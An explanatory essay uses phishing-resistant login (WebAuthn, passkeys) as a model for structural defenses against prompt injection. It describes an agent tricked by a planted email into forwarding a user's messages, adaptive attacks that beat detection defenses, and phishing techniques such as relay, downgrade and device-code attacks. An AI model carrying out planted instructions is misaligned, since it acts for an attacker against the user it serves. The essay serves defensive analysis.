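# Phishing-resistant authentication as a model for structural defenses against prompt injection

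## Phishing, prompt injection and the limits of detection

Phishing-resistant authentication is a group of login methods that protect an account even when its owner falls for a fake website. Its best-known standards, FIDO2 and WebAuthn, tie each login credential to the site where the user registered it, so a deceived user cannot give a fake site a usable credential. Prompt injection is a newer attack that targets language models. An attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model that reads the text may carry them out as if the user had given them. AI companies have put much of their effort into training models and filters to detect such instructions. Login security similarly relied on users to spot phishing, until some engineers designed methods that work even when users miss it. Whether developers can protect AI systems without relying on detection is an open engineering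 question.

### Phishing and relay phishing

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts in order to get a password, a payment or something else of value. Suppose Dana, an office worker, receives an email that seems to come from her company's payroll service. It says her next salary payment is on hold until she confirms her details. A link in the email opens a copy of the payroll login page, whose address differs from the real one by one letter. Dana enters her username and password, and the page sends them to the attacker.

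Many services responded to password theft by adding a second step at login. After Dana enters her password, the payroll service might ask for a six-digit code from an app on her phone, which expires after about half a minute. Or it might send her phone a notification with an "approve" button. A thief who has only a password stolen last week cannot get past either step.

Relay phishing gets around the second step by relaying the login in real time. Dana enters her password on the fake page, and the attacker's server immediately submits it to the real payroll service. When the real service prompts for the code, the fake page does too. Dana types in the code from her phone, and the attacker's server forwards it before it expires. The real service then logs the attacker in and returns a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, which the attacker keeps. Push approvals fail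 in the same way. The attacker's login attempt triggers the notification, and Dana taps "approve" because she expects a notification while logging in. Some services make the user match a number shown on the login page, but a fake page can display that number too.

The weakness is that a one-time code carries no information about where Dana typed it. A valid code correctly shows that someone has just read it off Dana's phone. The only remaining safeguard is that Dana might notice the wrong address.

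### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a user. The model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. For example, a tool call might contain the name of an email function followed by a recipient and a message. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there, perhaps with another tool call.

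Now suppose Dana asks an agent to summarize her inbox. The agent calls a tool that fetches her messages. One of them is from an attacker and contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Anthropic gives nearly this example in the system card, or safety report, that accompanied its model Claude Fable 5.1. If the attack works, the model produces a tool call that forwards the messages, and the software runs it exactly as it would run a call that Dana wanted.

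The attack is possible because a model receives the developer's standing instructions, Dana's request and the fetched emails as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models. Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train models to give the user's words priority over those of a document, but the marks only influence what the model is likely to do and do not enforce anything. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, said at a conference in June 2026 that no reliable mechanism separates the privileges of system prompts, user queries and retrieved content within the single sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP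 Researcher Warns*).

Attackers can also inject instructions directly, by typing them into the chat. Indirect injection, which a third party plants in untrusted content, is the more serious problem for agents because the user is the victim and may never see the planted text. It also seems harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came through the chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

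### Judging on the attacker's evidence

Dana at the fake login page and the model processing her inbox must each tell a real request from a fake one, and the attacker created most of the evidence. The attacker made the email, the logo and the page layout. Dana's browser shows the page's true address, but the attacker picked that address because it looks right. The planted email can likewise imitate a note from Dana, a system message or a routine step in the task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the manipulation of people into unsafe acts.

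A detection defense depends on a person, model or filter recognizing the attack. Examples include spam filters, staff training, training models to ignore planted instructions, and classifiers that scan incoming text for such instructions. A structural defense limits what a successful deception can do, whether or not anyone recognizes it. The case for structural defenses rests largely on how well detection has performed, and we now have good evidence of this for both people and models.

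### How well people detect phishing

In the largest recent field trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of several kinds of training, which appeared when an employee fell for a simulated attack. On average, trained employees' failure rate in later simulations was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to fail.

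Part of the explanation is that most employees barely looked at the training, and many closed the page at once. Those who completed an interactive version did somewhat better afterwards, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The choice of lure mattered far more than the training did. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy, and attackers are free to choose the more effective lure. These rates overstate how many accounts would be compromised, because not everyone who clicks a link goes on to give away a password. They still suggest that training, at least as employers commonly run it, does little to reduce the chance that phishing succeeds.

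Security experts can fall for phishing too. Troy Hunt has taught security for years and runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has appeared in a breach. In March 2025 he fell for a phishing email because, according to Willison, he was tired from jet lag. By Hunt's account, the email claimed that the newsletter service Mailchimp had restricted his account after a spam complaint. He entered his password and then a one-time code on a fake site, and within minutes the attacker exported a mailing list of about 16,000 addresses.

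Hunt's password manager had not offered to fill in the password, because the fake site's address did not match the one it had stored. This was in effect a correct detection, but Hunt could override it by entering the password by hand, and did. Legitimate companies often spread their logins over several addresses, so a missing autofill is a weak warning. An origin-bound credential such as a passkey works only at the site where the user registered it, so Hunt would have had no password to enter at the fake one.

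### How well models detect prompt injection

Current models resist known attacks well. Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan chose the benchmark's 1,804 attacks from entries to public competitions, keeping ones that transferred well between models. The attacks aim at harm that is hard to undo, such as leaks of private data or unintended payments. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. (Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.) OpenAI's latest models have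 also saturated the commonly used robustness tests, according to the company's *GPT-Red* (2026), which presents an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses.

A fixed benchmark tests a defense only against attacks written in advance. A real attacker can study the defense and change the attack until it works, which researchers call an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defenses this way. Most had originally reported near-zero attack success, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) lists some of the individual results. Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, and against sandwiching, which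 repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against two commercial-style filters, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and human attackers reached 100%.

The same gap can appear within a single detector. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector called Attention Tracker that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of a different set of attacks, and all of them once the attackers inserted suitable separator characters.

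Nasr and colleagues tested the defenses of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic provides a more current test. Gray Swan also makes an adaptive attacker called Shade, which combines search, machine learning and human insight. In 2026 the firm trained a stronger version and ran it on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table compares its results with those for the fixed attacks.

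| Model, with extended thinking | Fixed attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts | Stronger Shade: share of attempts that succeed | Stronger Shade, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The two tests cover different scenarios, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for the scenarios to explain. In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, an attacker with fifteen attempts against Fable 5.1 had a 0.3% chance of success, while more than half of Shade's single attempts worked.

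The 56.87% figure describes a system of two models. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content flags a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's software passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went that way, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is the best evidence there is that training can make a model very hard to deceive. But the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and Fable 5.1 might have done worse on those. Users, in any case, get the two models together. The results for Opus 5 are also a reason for caution, since Shade beat that model directly and not only its fallback.

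Anthropic calls the test highly permissive and does not regard it as a forecast of real attacks. Shade trained on the same scenarios it was then tested on, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up its agent. Results also vary a lot with the setting. On graphical interfaces, where the agent looks at a screen and clicks, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 2,800 attempts. In a browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack worked in any of the 110 scenarios. However, those browser attacks came from testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to those safeguards.

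### Why repeated attempts matter

A defense that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong, but Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's whole job is to find the remaining 1%. The arithmetic is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

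With *p* at 1% and a hundred attempts, this comes to about 63%.

Measured rates do not follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the 2025 baseline. On a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have produced about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate rises more slowly, presumably because some targets resist nearly every attack while others fail early. Even so, an attacker with a hundred attempts was more likely than not to succeed, and rival models did worse, with rates as high as 92%. The 2026 benchmark uses different attacks and stops at fifteen attempts, so the drop from 33.6% to 0.7% at ten attempts is better evidence that resistance improved than of how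 much it improved.

VentureBeat reports the same rise in attack success over repeated attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

Extra detection layers reduce the number of successful attacks, but a persistent attacker needs only one. In the stronger Shade test, Anthropic added probes that check the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40.

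Each failed attempt against a live target may alert the defender. Anthropic reasonably makes this point in defense of its models, but it matters less when the attempts go to different victims. As Anthropic also observes, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without aiming at anyone in particular. If an attack works once in a thousand times, a million such emails would compromise about a thousand agents, and no victim would have seen more than one attempt.

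### Limiting what a deception can do

Software engineers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a vulnerable program inserts them into its own query and runs them. Filters that looked for suspicious input did not solve it. Narisetty and colleagues recount that the solution was the parameterized query, in which the programmer sets the structure of the command first and adds the user's input afterwards. The database then treats the input as a value, whatever it contains, so nobody has to decide whether it looks malicious.

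That cure works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a program separate commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and a model learns to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably made a model separate the two, and conclude that software outside the model has to do it. For Dana's agent, the crudest version would be to remove every tool that can send data out while the agent summarizes her inbox. The planted email might still deceive the model and make the summary wrong, but the model could not forward anything. Researchers have so far tested few such designs against the kind of adaptive attacks that broke the detectors.

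Commercial products already mix the two approaches. For detection, OpenAI trains its models to recognize injections and scans for them automatically. It also runs agents in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, and lets users keep an agent logged out of their accounts while it browses. These measures help even if the model falls for an attack, though a logged-out agent can't do tasks that need the account. OpenAI also has its agents ask the user to confirm important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. A confirmation can stop a deceived model, but only if the user notices that something is wrong. Dana didn't notice when she approved the attacker's login on her phone.

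## How WebAuthn ties a credential to one site

Dana's one-time code worked for the attacker because the code did not depend on where she typed it. WebAuthn replaces the code with a digital signature that covers the address of the page requesting it. The browser fills in that address, so the protection does not depend on whether Dana believes the page is real.

The approach grew out of work at Google on small USB devices that confirm a login when the user touches them. In *Security Keys*, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues (2016) describe the attackers these devices have to withstand. One kind copies a bank's website and hosts the copy at a lookalike address such as bamk.com. The engineers write that "we assume that most users will fall for this trick". They therefore had the browser and the device compare addresses instead of relying on the user's alertness.

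### U2F, FIDO2, WebAuthn and passkeys

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, standardized Google's design as Universal Second Factor (U2F). A U2F key provides only the second step of a login, after the user types a password. Its successor, FIDO2, also allows logins with no password. FIDO2 consists of two specifications, WebAuthn and the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP). WebAuthn covers how a website asks a browser for a signature and how the site's server checks the result. CTAP covers how the browser talks to an authenticator, which is the security key, phone or password manager that holds the user's private keys. U2F keys still work with WebAuthn sites because their signatures have the same layout and a server can check them with the same procedure.

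The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, publishes WebAuthn. *Web Authentication* (2026) defines a passkey as a credential that an authenticator can find given only the site's identity, so the user does not need to enter a username. Some passkeys stay on one device for life, but most consumers use the word to mean those that sync between a person's devices.

WebAuthn reached Level 3 on 25 August 2026. Level 1 dates from March 2019 and Level 2 from April 2021, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026), which describes Level 3 as mostly ratifying what browsers have done since 2024. Level 3 remains compatible with both earlier versions, as a former editor of the standard notes on the blog self-issued. Between Levels 2 and 3, the FIDO Alliance published CTAP 2.2 and 2.3. W3C's working group plans to add more features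 in Level 4.

### Registration

Suppose Dana's bank has its login page at https://login.bank.com. She logs in with her password and chooses to add a passkey. In WebAuthn's terms, the bank is the relying party, the service that will later check her credential. Its server sends her browser a challenge (a string of fresh random bytes), an identifier for her account, and a relying party ID.

The relying party ID is a domain name that determines where the credential will work. A page can choose its own full domain or a parent of that domain, so a page at login.bank.com can choose either login.bank.com or bank.com. It cannot choose "com", which unrelated sites share, or a domain that belongs to someone else. The browser enforces these rules before it contacts the authenticator.

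Dana then touches her security key or unlocks her phone, and the authenticator generates a new key pair. The private key produces signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them but not to produce them. The authenticator stores the private key with the name bank.com and returns the public key and a credential ID. The bank's server confirms that the response contains the challenge it sent and an origin it expects. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a page, such as https://login.bank.com, which omits the default port. The server then saves the public key in Dana's account.

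A thief who stole the bank's database would now find only public keys, which cannot be used to log in. Dana's authenticator makes a separate key pair for each site, so she has nothing to reuse on another one. W3C expects an authenticator never to reveal a private key to anyone, including its owner, so a caller posing as the bank cannot persuade Dana to read hers out.

### Login

When Dana comes back, the login takes these steps:

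1. The bank's server sends the page a new challenge. The page passes it to the browser and asks for a signature with a credential for bank.com.
2. The browser compares bank.com with the address of the page. If the page is not at bank.com or one of its subdomains, the request normally ends in an error.
3. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the type of operation, the challenge and the page's origin. The page supplies the challenge, but the browser fills in the origin itself.
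4. The browser computes a hash of the client data, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It sends the authenticator this hash and the relying party ID.
5. The authenticator looks for a credential stored under exactly that relying party ID. If it has one, it asks Dana to touch or unlock the device.
6. The authenticator writes a record of its own, the authenticator data, and signs the two records together.
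7. The browser hands the signature and both records to the page, which forwards them to the bank's server.

In symbols, with ‖ for joining two strings of bytes, the signature is

Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)).

For an ordinary login, the authenticator data can be as short as 37 bytes, containing a hash of the relying party ID, a byte of yes-or-no flags and a counter. The authenticator receives only a hash of the client data, so it never reads the data itself. This keeps the device simple enough to build cheaply, but the device must rely on the browser to report which site is requesting the login.

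The bank's server finds the public key it saved for Dana and checks the signature. It also goes through the contents of both records.

| Signed item | Who writes it | What the server requires |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Browser | The value for a login, so that nobody can pass off a signature from a registration |
| Challenge | Browser, copied from the page's request | The challenge the server issued for this login |
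| Origin | Browser | An address on which the bank expects its customers to log in |
| Hash of the relying party ID | Authenticator | The hash of bank.com |
| User-present flag | Authenticator | Set |
| User-verified flag | Authenticator | Set, if the bank requires a PIN or biometric check |
| Signature counter | Authenticator | Normally higher than last time; if not, someone may have cloned the device |

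The challenge makes each signature valid for a single login. If an attacker records an exchange and replays it later, the server will reject the old challenge. One-time codes also work only once, but they don't include the origin or the relying party ID.

### A user who is completely fooled

Suppose Dana receives an email about a suspicious payment and follows its link to bamk.com, a perfect copy of her bank's site. She trusts the page and will do anything it asks. As in relay phishing, the attacker's server has meanwhile connected to the real bank and started a login in her name. The server now has a live challenge from the bank and needs a signature for it.

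An attacker at bamk.com might first ask Dana's browser for her bank.com credential. Because bamk.com is neither bank.com nor a subdomain of it, the browser returns a security error without passing the request to her authenticator. Dana gets no prompt, so she can't approve the request even if she wants to.

The attacker can avoid that error by asking for a credential that belongs to bamk.com. The browser allows this, since a site may always ask for its own credentials. Dana's authenticator then searches for a credential under bamk.com and finds none. The attacker might also request the bank's credential by its ID, which some servers send to anyone who begins a login. The authenticator looks up the ID, finds that it stored the credential under bank.com, and removes it from the list of candidates. In the U2F version that Lang and colleagues describe, the key returns the same error as it would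 for an ID it has never seen, so the error does not reveal to the attacker that Dana has an account at the bank.

A more patient attacker could have the fake page invite Dana to "renew" her passkey. She agrees, and her authenticator creates a new credential for bamk.com. The fake page can now get real signatures, and it asks for one over the bank's live challenge. When the attacker forwards the result, the bank's server rejects it because it has no record of the new key, the client data gives the origin as https://bamk.com, and the authenticator data contains the hash of the wrong domain. The attacker could edit the client data to read https://login.bank.com, but the authenticator signed a hash of the original client data, so the signature would no longer match.

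In that last case the missing key alone would have been enough, and the server's origin check can look redundant. It matters more when an attacker gains control of a page inside the bank's own domain, say a forgotten marketing site at promo.bank.com. The browser accepts bank.com as a relying party ID for that page, and the authenticator signs with Dana's real key. The signed client data then gives https://promo.bank.com as the origin. A server that expects logins only from https://login.bank.com will refuse it, but a server that accepts any subdomain will let the attacker in. (If the bank had registered the credential under login.bank.com, the browser would have stopped this attack too.)

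A more convincing copy of the site or a larger number of emails would not have changed any of these results. Each message leads to the same comparison between two domain names, and bamk.com fails it just as any other wrong name would. The attacker would instead have to forge a signature. Lang and colleagues chose an algorithm with 128-bit security, which means that the best attack they knew of would take around 2¹²⁸ operations. The fake page can still prompt Dana for a password and a code if the bank continues to accept them, and many real attacks on passkey users work this way.

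### What the user still does

Dana still has to prove that a person is present, usually by touching the device, and on many devices she also unlocks the credential with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. Some early keys tested for presence with a touch sensor and others with a button, and one model worked only for a short time after the user plugged it in. WebAuthn requires a presence test for every login signature, which makes it harder for malicious software on Dana's computer to use her key without her knowledge.

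Unlike a password, the PIN does not go to the bank. The authenticator checks it locally and sends only confirmation that the check succeeded. If Dana types her PIN into the fake site, the attacker can't use it without the device.

Neither job requires Dana to judge whether the site is real. W3C distinguishes a gesture, such as a touch, from consent, which it takes to include reading and understanding the prompt. A good authenticator shows which site made the request, and careful users may read this, but the protection against a lookalike site also holds for people who touch the key without reading anything.

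NIST, the US standards agency, makes this the test of whether a login method counts as phishing-resistant. Its current *Digital Identity Guidelines* define phishing resistance as the ability of a protocol to keep authentication secrets and valid outputs from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. The definition applies however that person reached the fake site, so a poisoned search result counts as phishing just as an email does. NIST excludes every method in which the user types in a code, even a stronger or shorter-lived one, because typing does not tie the code to the login session.

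### What has to be trusted instead

Dana no longer has to judge whether a site is genuine, but this protection depends on several other things working correctly, starting with the browser. The browser decides which relying party IDs a page may use and writes the origin into the client data. A malicious browser could write https://login.bank.com while showing Dana a fake page, and if she touched her key, the bank would accept the signature. Lang and colleagues assume that malware on a user's computer can run with full privileges and take any cookies and passwords it finds. Security keys make such attacks harder but do not make an infected computer safe.

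The browser in turn relies on domain names and on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and lets a site prove its domain name with a certificate. Browsers let a website use WebAuthn only over a secure connection established without errors. An attacker can appear to Dana's browser as the real bank by taking over the bank's domain, or by tricking a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for it and also redirecting her traffic.

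NIST recognizes two ways to achieve phishing resistance. WebAuthn uses verifier name binding, which ties the credential to the site's domain name. The alternative, channel binding, has the user's device sign an identifier of the encrypted connection. An impostor with a fraudulent certificate has one connection to the user and another to the real site, so a signature made for the first is invalid on the second. For this reason, NIST considers channel binding more secure, though it accepts both. US federal employees' smart cards use channel binding.

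Google's original security keys included a form of channel binding where the browser and server supported it. The first two levels of WebAuthn also included a field for Token Binding, a similar technique, but Level 3 only reserves the field's name. In practice, the web uses the weaker method of tying a credential to a site's domain without also tying it to the connection. This seems reasonable because faking a certificate is far harder than registering a misspelled domain, but it means passkeys depend on registrars and certificate authorities doing their work well.

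Companies often run several domains, and a passkey for example.com would not normally work at example.co.uk. WebAuthn Level 3 lets a company publish a list of related origins at a fixed location on its main domain. When a page at example.co.uk requests an example.com credential, the browser downloads the list and allows it if the page's origin is listed. An attacker cannot add bamk.com to the bank's list without gaining control of the bank's web server.

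Someone still has to decide which addresses belong together. Troy Hunt had to decide for himself when his password manager did not offer to fill in his password, and he got it wrong. With related origins, the company's engineers decide once for all users, in a file that others can inspect. They can also make mistakes, and every domain they list is one more place from which an attacker could request the credential. Browsers that support the feature must handle at least five distinct names, and W3C advises them to set an upper limit to prevent abuse. Country versions of one name, such as example.de and example.co.uk, count as one. PPC Land points out that for a retailer with eleven brands, the names late in the list may not work.

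The authenticator must keep its private keys secret and apply the relying party check correctly. Some authenticators are separate devices with tamper-resistant chips, while others are software inside the browser. W3C cautions that data from an authenticator inside the browser may be no more trustworthy than data from the browser itself. If a private key is synced, its security also depends on the syncing service, because copies of the key pass through it. A site can ask for attestation, a signed statement of what model of authenticator created the credential. Employers may want this, but sites don't receive it by default.

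Last, the bank's server must generate unpredictable challenges and carry out the checks in the table. The promo.bank.com example shows how a lax server rule can defeat the protection even when every other component works correctly. A fairly small number of specialist teams build most of these components and can test them and send out fixes, which nobody can do for users' attention.

### Evidence from Google

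The longest published study of a deployment is by Lang and colleagues, the inventors of security keys. It covers two years in which Google gave the keys to more than 50,000 employees and also offered them to consumers. The researchers timed full logins by employees over two days, and the second step alone for consumers over several days in 2016. Keys were faster than one-time codes in both groups. During the period studied, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, and none with security keys did. The codes also led to more support requests per employee throughout, and Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year.

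Google did not assign the methods at random, and the keys were faster partly because most employees received a tiny one that stayed in the USB port, so they did not have to find it first. Still, the results suggest that stronger security need not mean more trouble for the user. Cost was also less of an obstacle than one might expect. Google issued about two keys per employee, each priced similarly to the code-generating devices they replaced, and consumers could buy a key for as little as $6.

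The researchers base their case for the security of the keys on the protocol. The study did not measure phishing. They say that users are now protected against it, including against known campaigns, but that this benefit is hard to quantify because they can observe it only as something that did not happen.

Google later told the journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018) that no one had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since it began requiring security keys in early 2017, about a year and a half before. A spokesperson put it slightly differently, saying the company had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it introduced the keys.

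This is a company's statement about itself, and it includes no count of takeovers from earlier years, so we can't calculate how much the keys reduced them. The spokesperson's wording also doesn't rule out takeovers that nobody noticed. Google also has unusual advantages, since it controls its employees' computers, its login servers and a major browser, and can require every employee to use a key.

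Even with those reservations, vigilance does not easily explain Google's record. A well-chosen lure fooled many employees in the hospital trial, and a company as large and important as Google attracts capable attackers. Google's staff may well be more careful than hospital staff, but it is very unlikely that none of 85,000 people believed a fake login page in eighteen months. More plausibly, some of them did but had nothing usable to give it. Requiring keys probably mattered as much as the technology. Most employees had switched to keys by the end of 2015, but the clean record Google reports starts when it stopped accepting anything else.

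### Adoption by 2026

When Krebs wrote in 2018, only a handful of well-known sites supported security keys, including Google, Facebook, Dropbox and GitHub. Biometric Update's *Biometric login with WebAuthn online authentication standard gets final W3C approval* reports that when W3C approved the first version of WebAuthn in March 2019, Windows 10, Android, Chrome, Firefox and Edge already supported it and Apple was testing it in Safari.

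Large services have begun to require passkeys for some tasks. According to PPC Land, Google Ads has required one since 15 July 2026 for sensitive actions such as changing who has access to an account. Three weeks later it extended the rule to developers who generate new long-lived access tokens for its API. The change forced advertising agencies whose staff shared one login to set up an account for each person who performs these actions.

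Level 3 also standardizes a way to create passkeys without effort from the user. After a password login, a site can have the browser create a passkey in the background, provided the user has agreed to this in some form beforehand. Safari has supported this since September 2024. It should considerably increase the number of accounts with a passkey, but that number is a poor measure of protection, because an account that keeps its password is still open to anyone who can talk the user into typing it. Google's employees were better protected because they could not fall back on a password alone.

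Payment companies have started using passkeys to confirm payments made by AI agents. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank completed one such payment in April 2026, and the FIDO Alliance set up working groups on agent payments the following month. A passkey can establish that the account holder approved the payment on the bank's real site, but not whether the agent chose the payee because of an instruction planted in an email.

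## Attacks that origin-bound credentials do not stop

Dana's passkey gives a fake bank site nothing it can use, but an attacker has other ways to reach her account or her money. They fall into four classes:

1. The attacker gets Dana to log in with a weaker method that her account still accepts.
2. The attacker gains access to the account by another route, such as a stolen session cookie or a passkey of the attacker's own.
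3. The attacker controls something that WebAuthn trusts, such as the browser.
4. The attacker persuades Dana to do something harmful herself, on the real site.

### Fallback to a weaker login

A site that accepts passkeys usually also accepts a weaker login method, for customers who have lost their device. An attacker relaying a login can choose the weaker method on the real site and ask Dana for that credential instead. Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021) call this a downgrade attack in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* In their version, the fake page first asks for the security key. The user touches it, the attacker ignores the useless response, and the page asks for a one-time code, which looks to the user like an extra layer of security.

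The researchers checked the top 100 websites in Alexa's traffic ranking. Twenty-three supported FIDO keys, and all 23 let users log in with a weaker alternative. Most of these sites required users to set up the alternative before adding a key.

The researchers then tried the attack on 51 people in Ottawa and Zürich. Each participant played a new employee at a technology company, received a laptop, a phone and a security key, and worked through 15 emails, four of which led to a fake Google login page. Twenty-eight participants (55%) entered their login details and showed no awareness of phishing when interviewed afterwards. The researchers judged another 18 (35%) potentially susceptible. Of these, 17 had noticed something suspicious but submitted their details anyway. The other five participants noticed the phishing and submitted nothing.

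The participants were protecting an invented person's account and had little experience with security keys, so 55% is a poor estimate of how often the attack would work in practice. The researchers also looked for participants whom the key had saved from phishing and found none, which is a more useful result. The five who escaped had noticed ordinary warning signs, such as an odd address, and would have noticed them without a key.

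Attackers have tried this on real users. Okta, which sells login software to companies, has seen them urge privileged users to unplug their security keys. More recently, they have sent users to pages that make a key seem defective, according to Okta's *Threat actors*. *Don’t Phish-let Me Down* (2025), from the email security company Proofpoint, demonstrates a more automated attack on Microsoft accounts. The attacker's server poses as a browser that does not support passkeys, so Microsoft's login page offers other methods. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use this technique, perhaps because many accounts have no passkey and are easier to attack. All of these attacks fail if the account has no weaker login method.

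Removing the weaker methods is hard because people lose their keys. If a key is the only way in, a customer who loses it is locked out until the service verifies their identity another way. Ulqinaku and colleagues note that doing this by hand is expensive and does not scale to millions of users. At the time of their study, Google ran an opt-in program for people such as politicians and journalists that accepted only security keys. Members had to register at least two, at around $20 each, and Google warned that restoring access without either could take a few days. A service that removes the weaker methods must also stop supporting older apps and devices that can't use passkeys, because an attacker could pretend to be one of them.

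Account recovery is another way to log in, so an attacker can get around a strong key if the recovery process is weak. Okta reports that a group active since at least June 2026 targets companies that let employees reset their own passwords. The attacker phones an employee, triggers a reset during the call and persuades the employee to approve it.

Ulqinaku and colleagues recommend allowing only alternatives that resist phishing as well as a security key does, such as a second key or a passkey on a phone, and holding recovery to the same standard. This is realistic for an employer, whose help desk can ask people to show up in person, but much harder for a free consumer service. Synced passkeys help because they survive the loss of one device, but a user who loses access to the syncing account still has to go through recovery.

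An organization can also protect its important systems well and overlook an account. *Kurt Got Got*, published by the cloud hosting company Fly.io in October 2025, describes how an attacker phished the company's chief executive, Kurt Mackey. Fly.io kept its infrastructure behind a Google login that required phishing-resistant authentication, but it had never applied that requirement to its X account, which used an old shared login. Mackey followed a fake alert about one of the company's posts to a lookalike site and entered the password there. The attacker replaced the second login step, and Fly.io needed X's help and about 15 hours to recover the account. The damage was small, mainly a cryptocurrency scam posted in the company's name. Fly.io now uses passkeys for X as well.

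### Access by another route

After Dana logs in, her bank relies on the session cookie in her browser instead of asking for a new signature each time she opens a page. At the end of Proofpoint's demonstration, the researchers loaded a stolen cookie into their own browser and were logged in as the victim without a password or code. A relay site cannot get a cookie from a passkey login, but malware on Dana's computer can copy one after she logs in to the real site.

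Shorter sessions and repeated passkey checks before sensitive actions make a stolen cookie less useful, but they interrupt the user more often. A service can also tie a session to a key stored on the device so that a copied cookie does not work elsewhere, though the browser and the service must both support this.

Device-code phishing takes place on the genuine login page. It abuses a login feature for devices such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The television displays a short code, and the user logs in on the service's website from a phone and enters the code there. The service then sends the television an access token, a piece of data that lets software use the account. In the attack, the attacker starts this process on their own device and sends the code to Dana. If she enters it and logs in, the service sends the token to the attacker.

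Taiwo and Dubree (2026), in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, point out that the victim completes a real sign-in at a Microsoft address and sees legitimate prompts. Dana could log in with her passkey and every check would pass, since she is on the right site, but she is mistaken about whose device she is connecting.

Okta's *Device code phishing* (2026) cites a 15-fold increase in these attacks on Microsoft 365 users since the start of the year, measured by the security company Push Security. Some groups appear to have switched to this method from relay phishing. In May, the FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned of a subscription service that gives less skilled attackers AI-generated lures and tools to capture tokens.

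The FBI advises companies to block device codes except where a business process needs them. To do this, a company has to identify those processes and maintain the exceptions. If an attack has already succeeded, resetting the password is not enough. *Revisiting sound guidance* (Walton, 2026) explains that the company must also revoke the account's sessions.

Consent phishing is similar but needs no code. The attacker creates an app with a harmless name and asks Dana to let it read her email. She sees a real permission request on the real site and clicks "allow". An employer can require an administrator to approve each app first. Employees then have to wait for useful apps, and the administrator has to judge which ones are safe.

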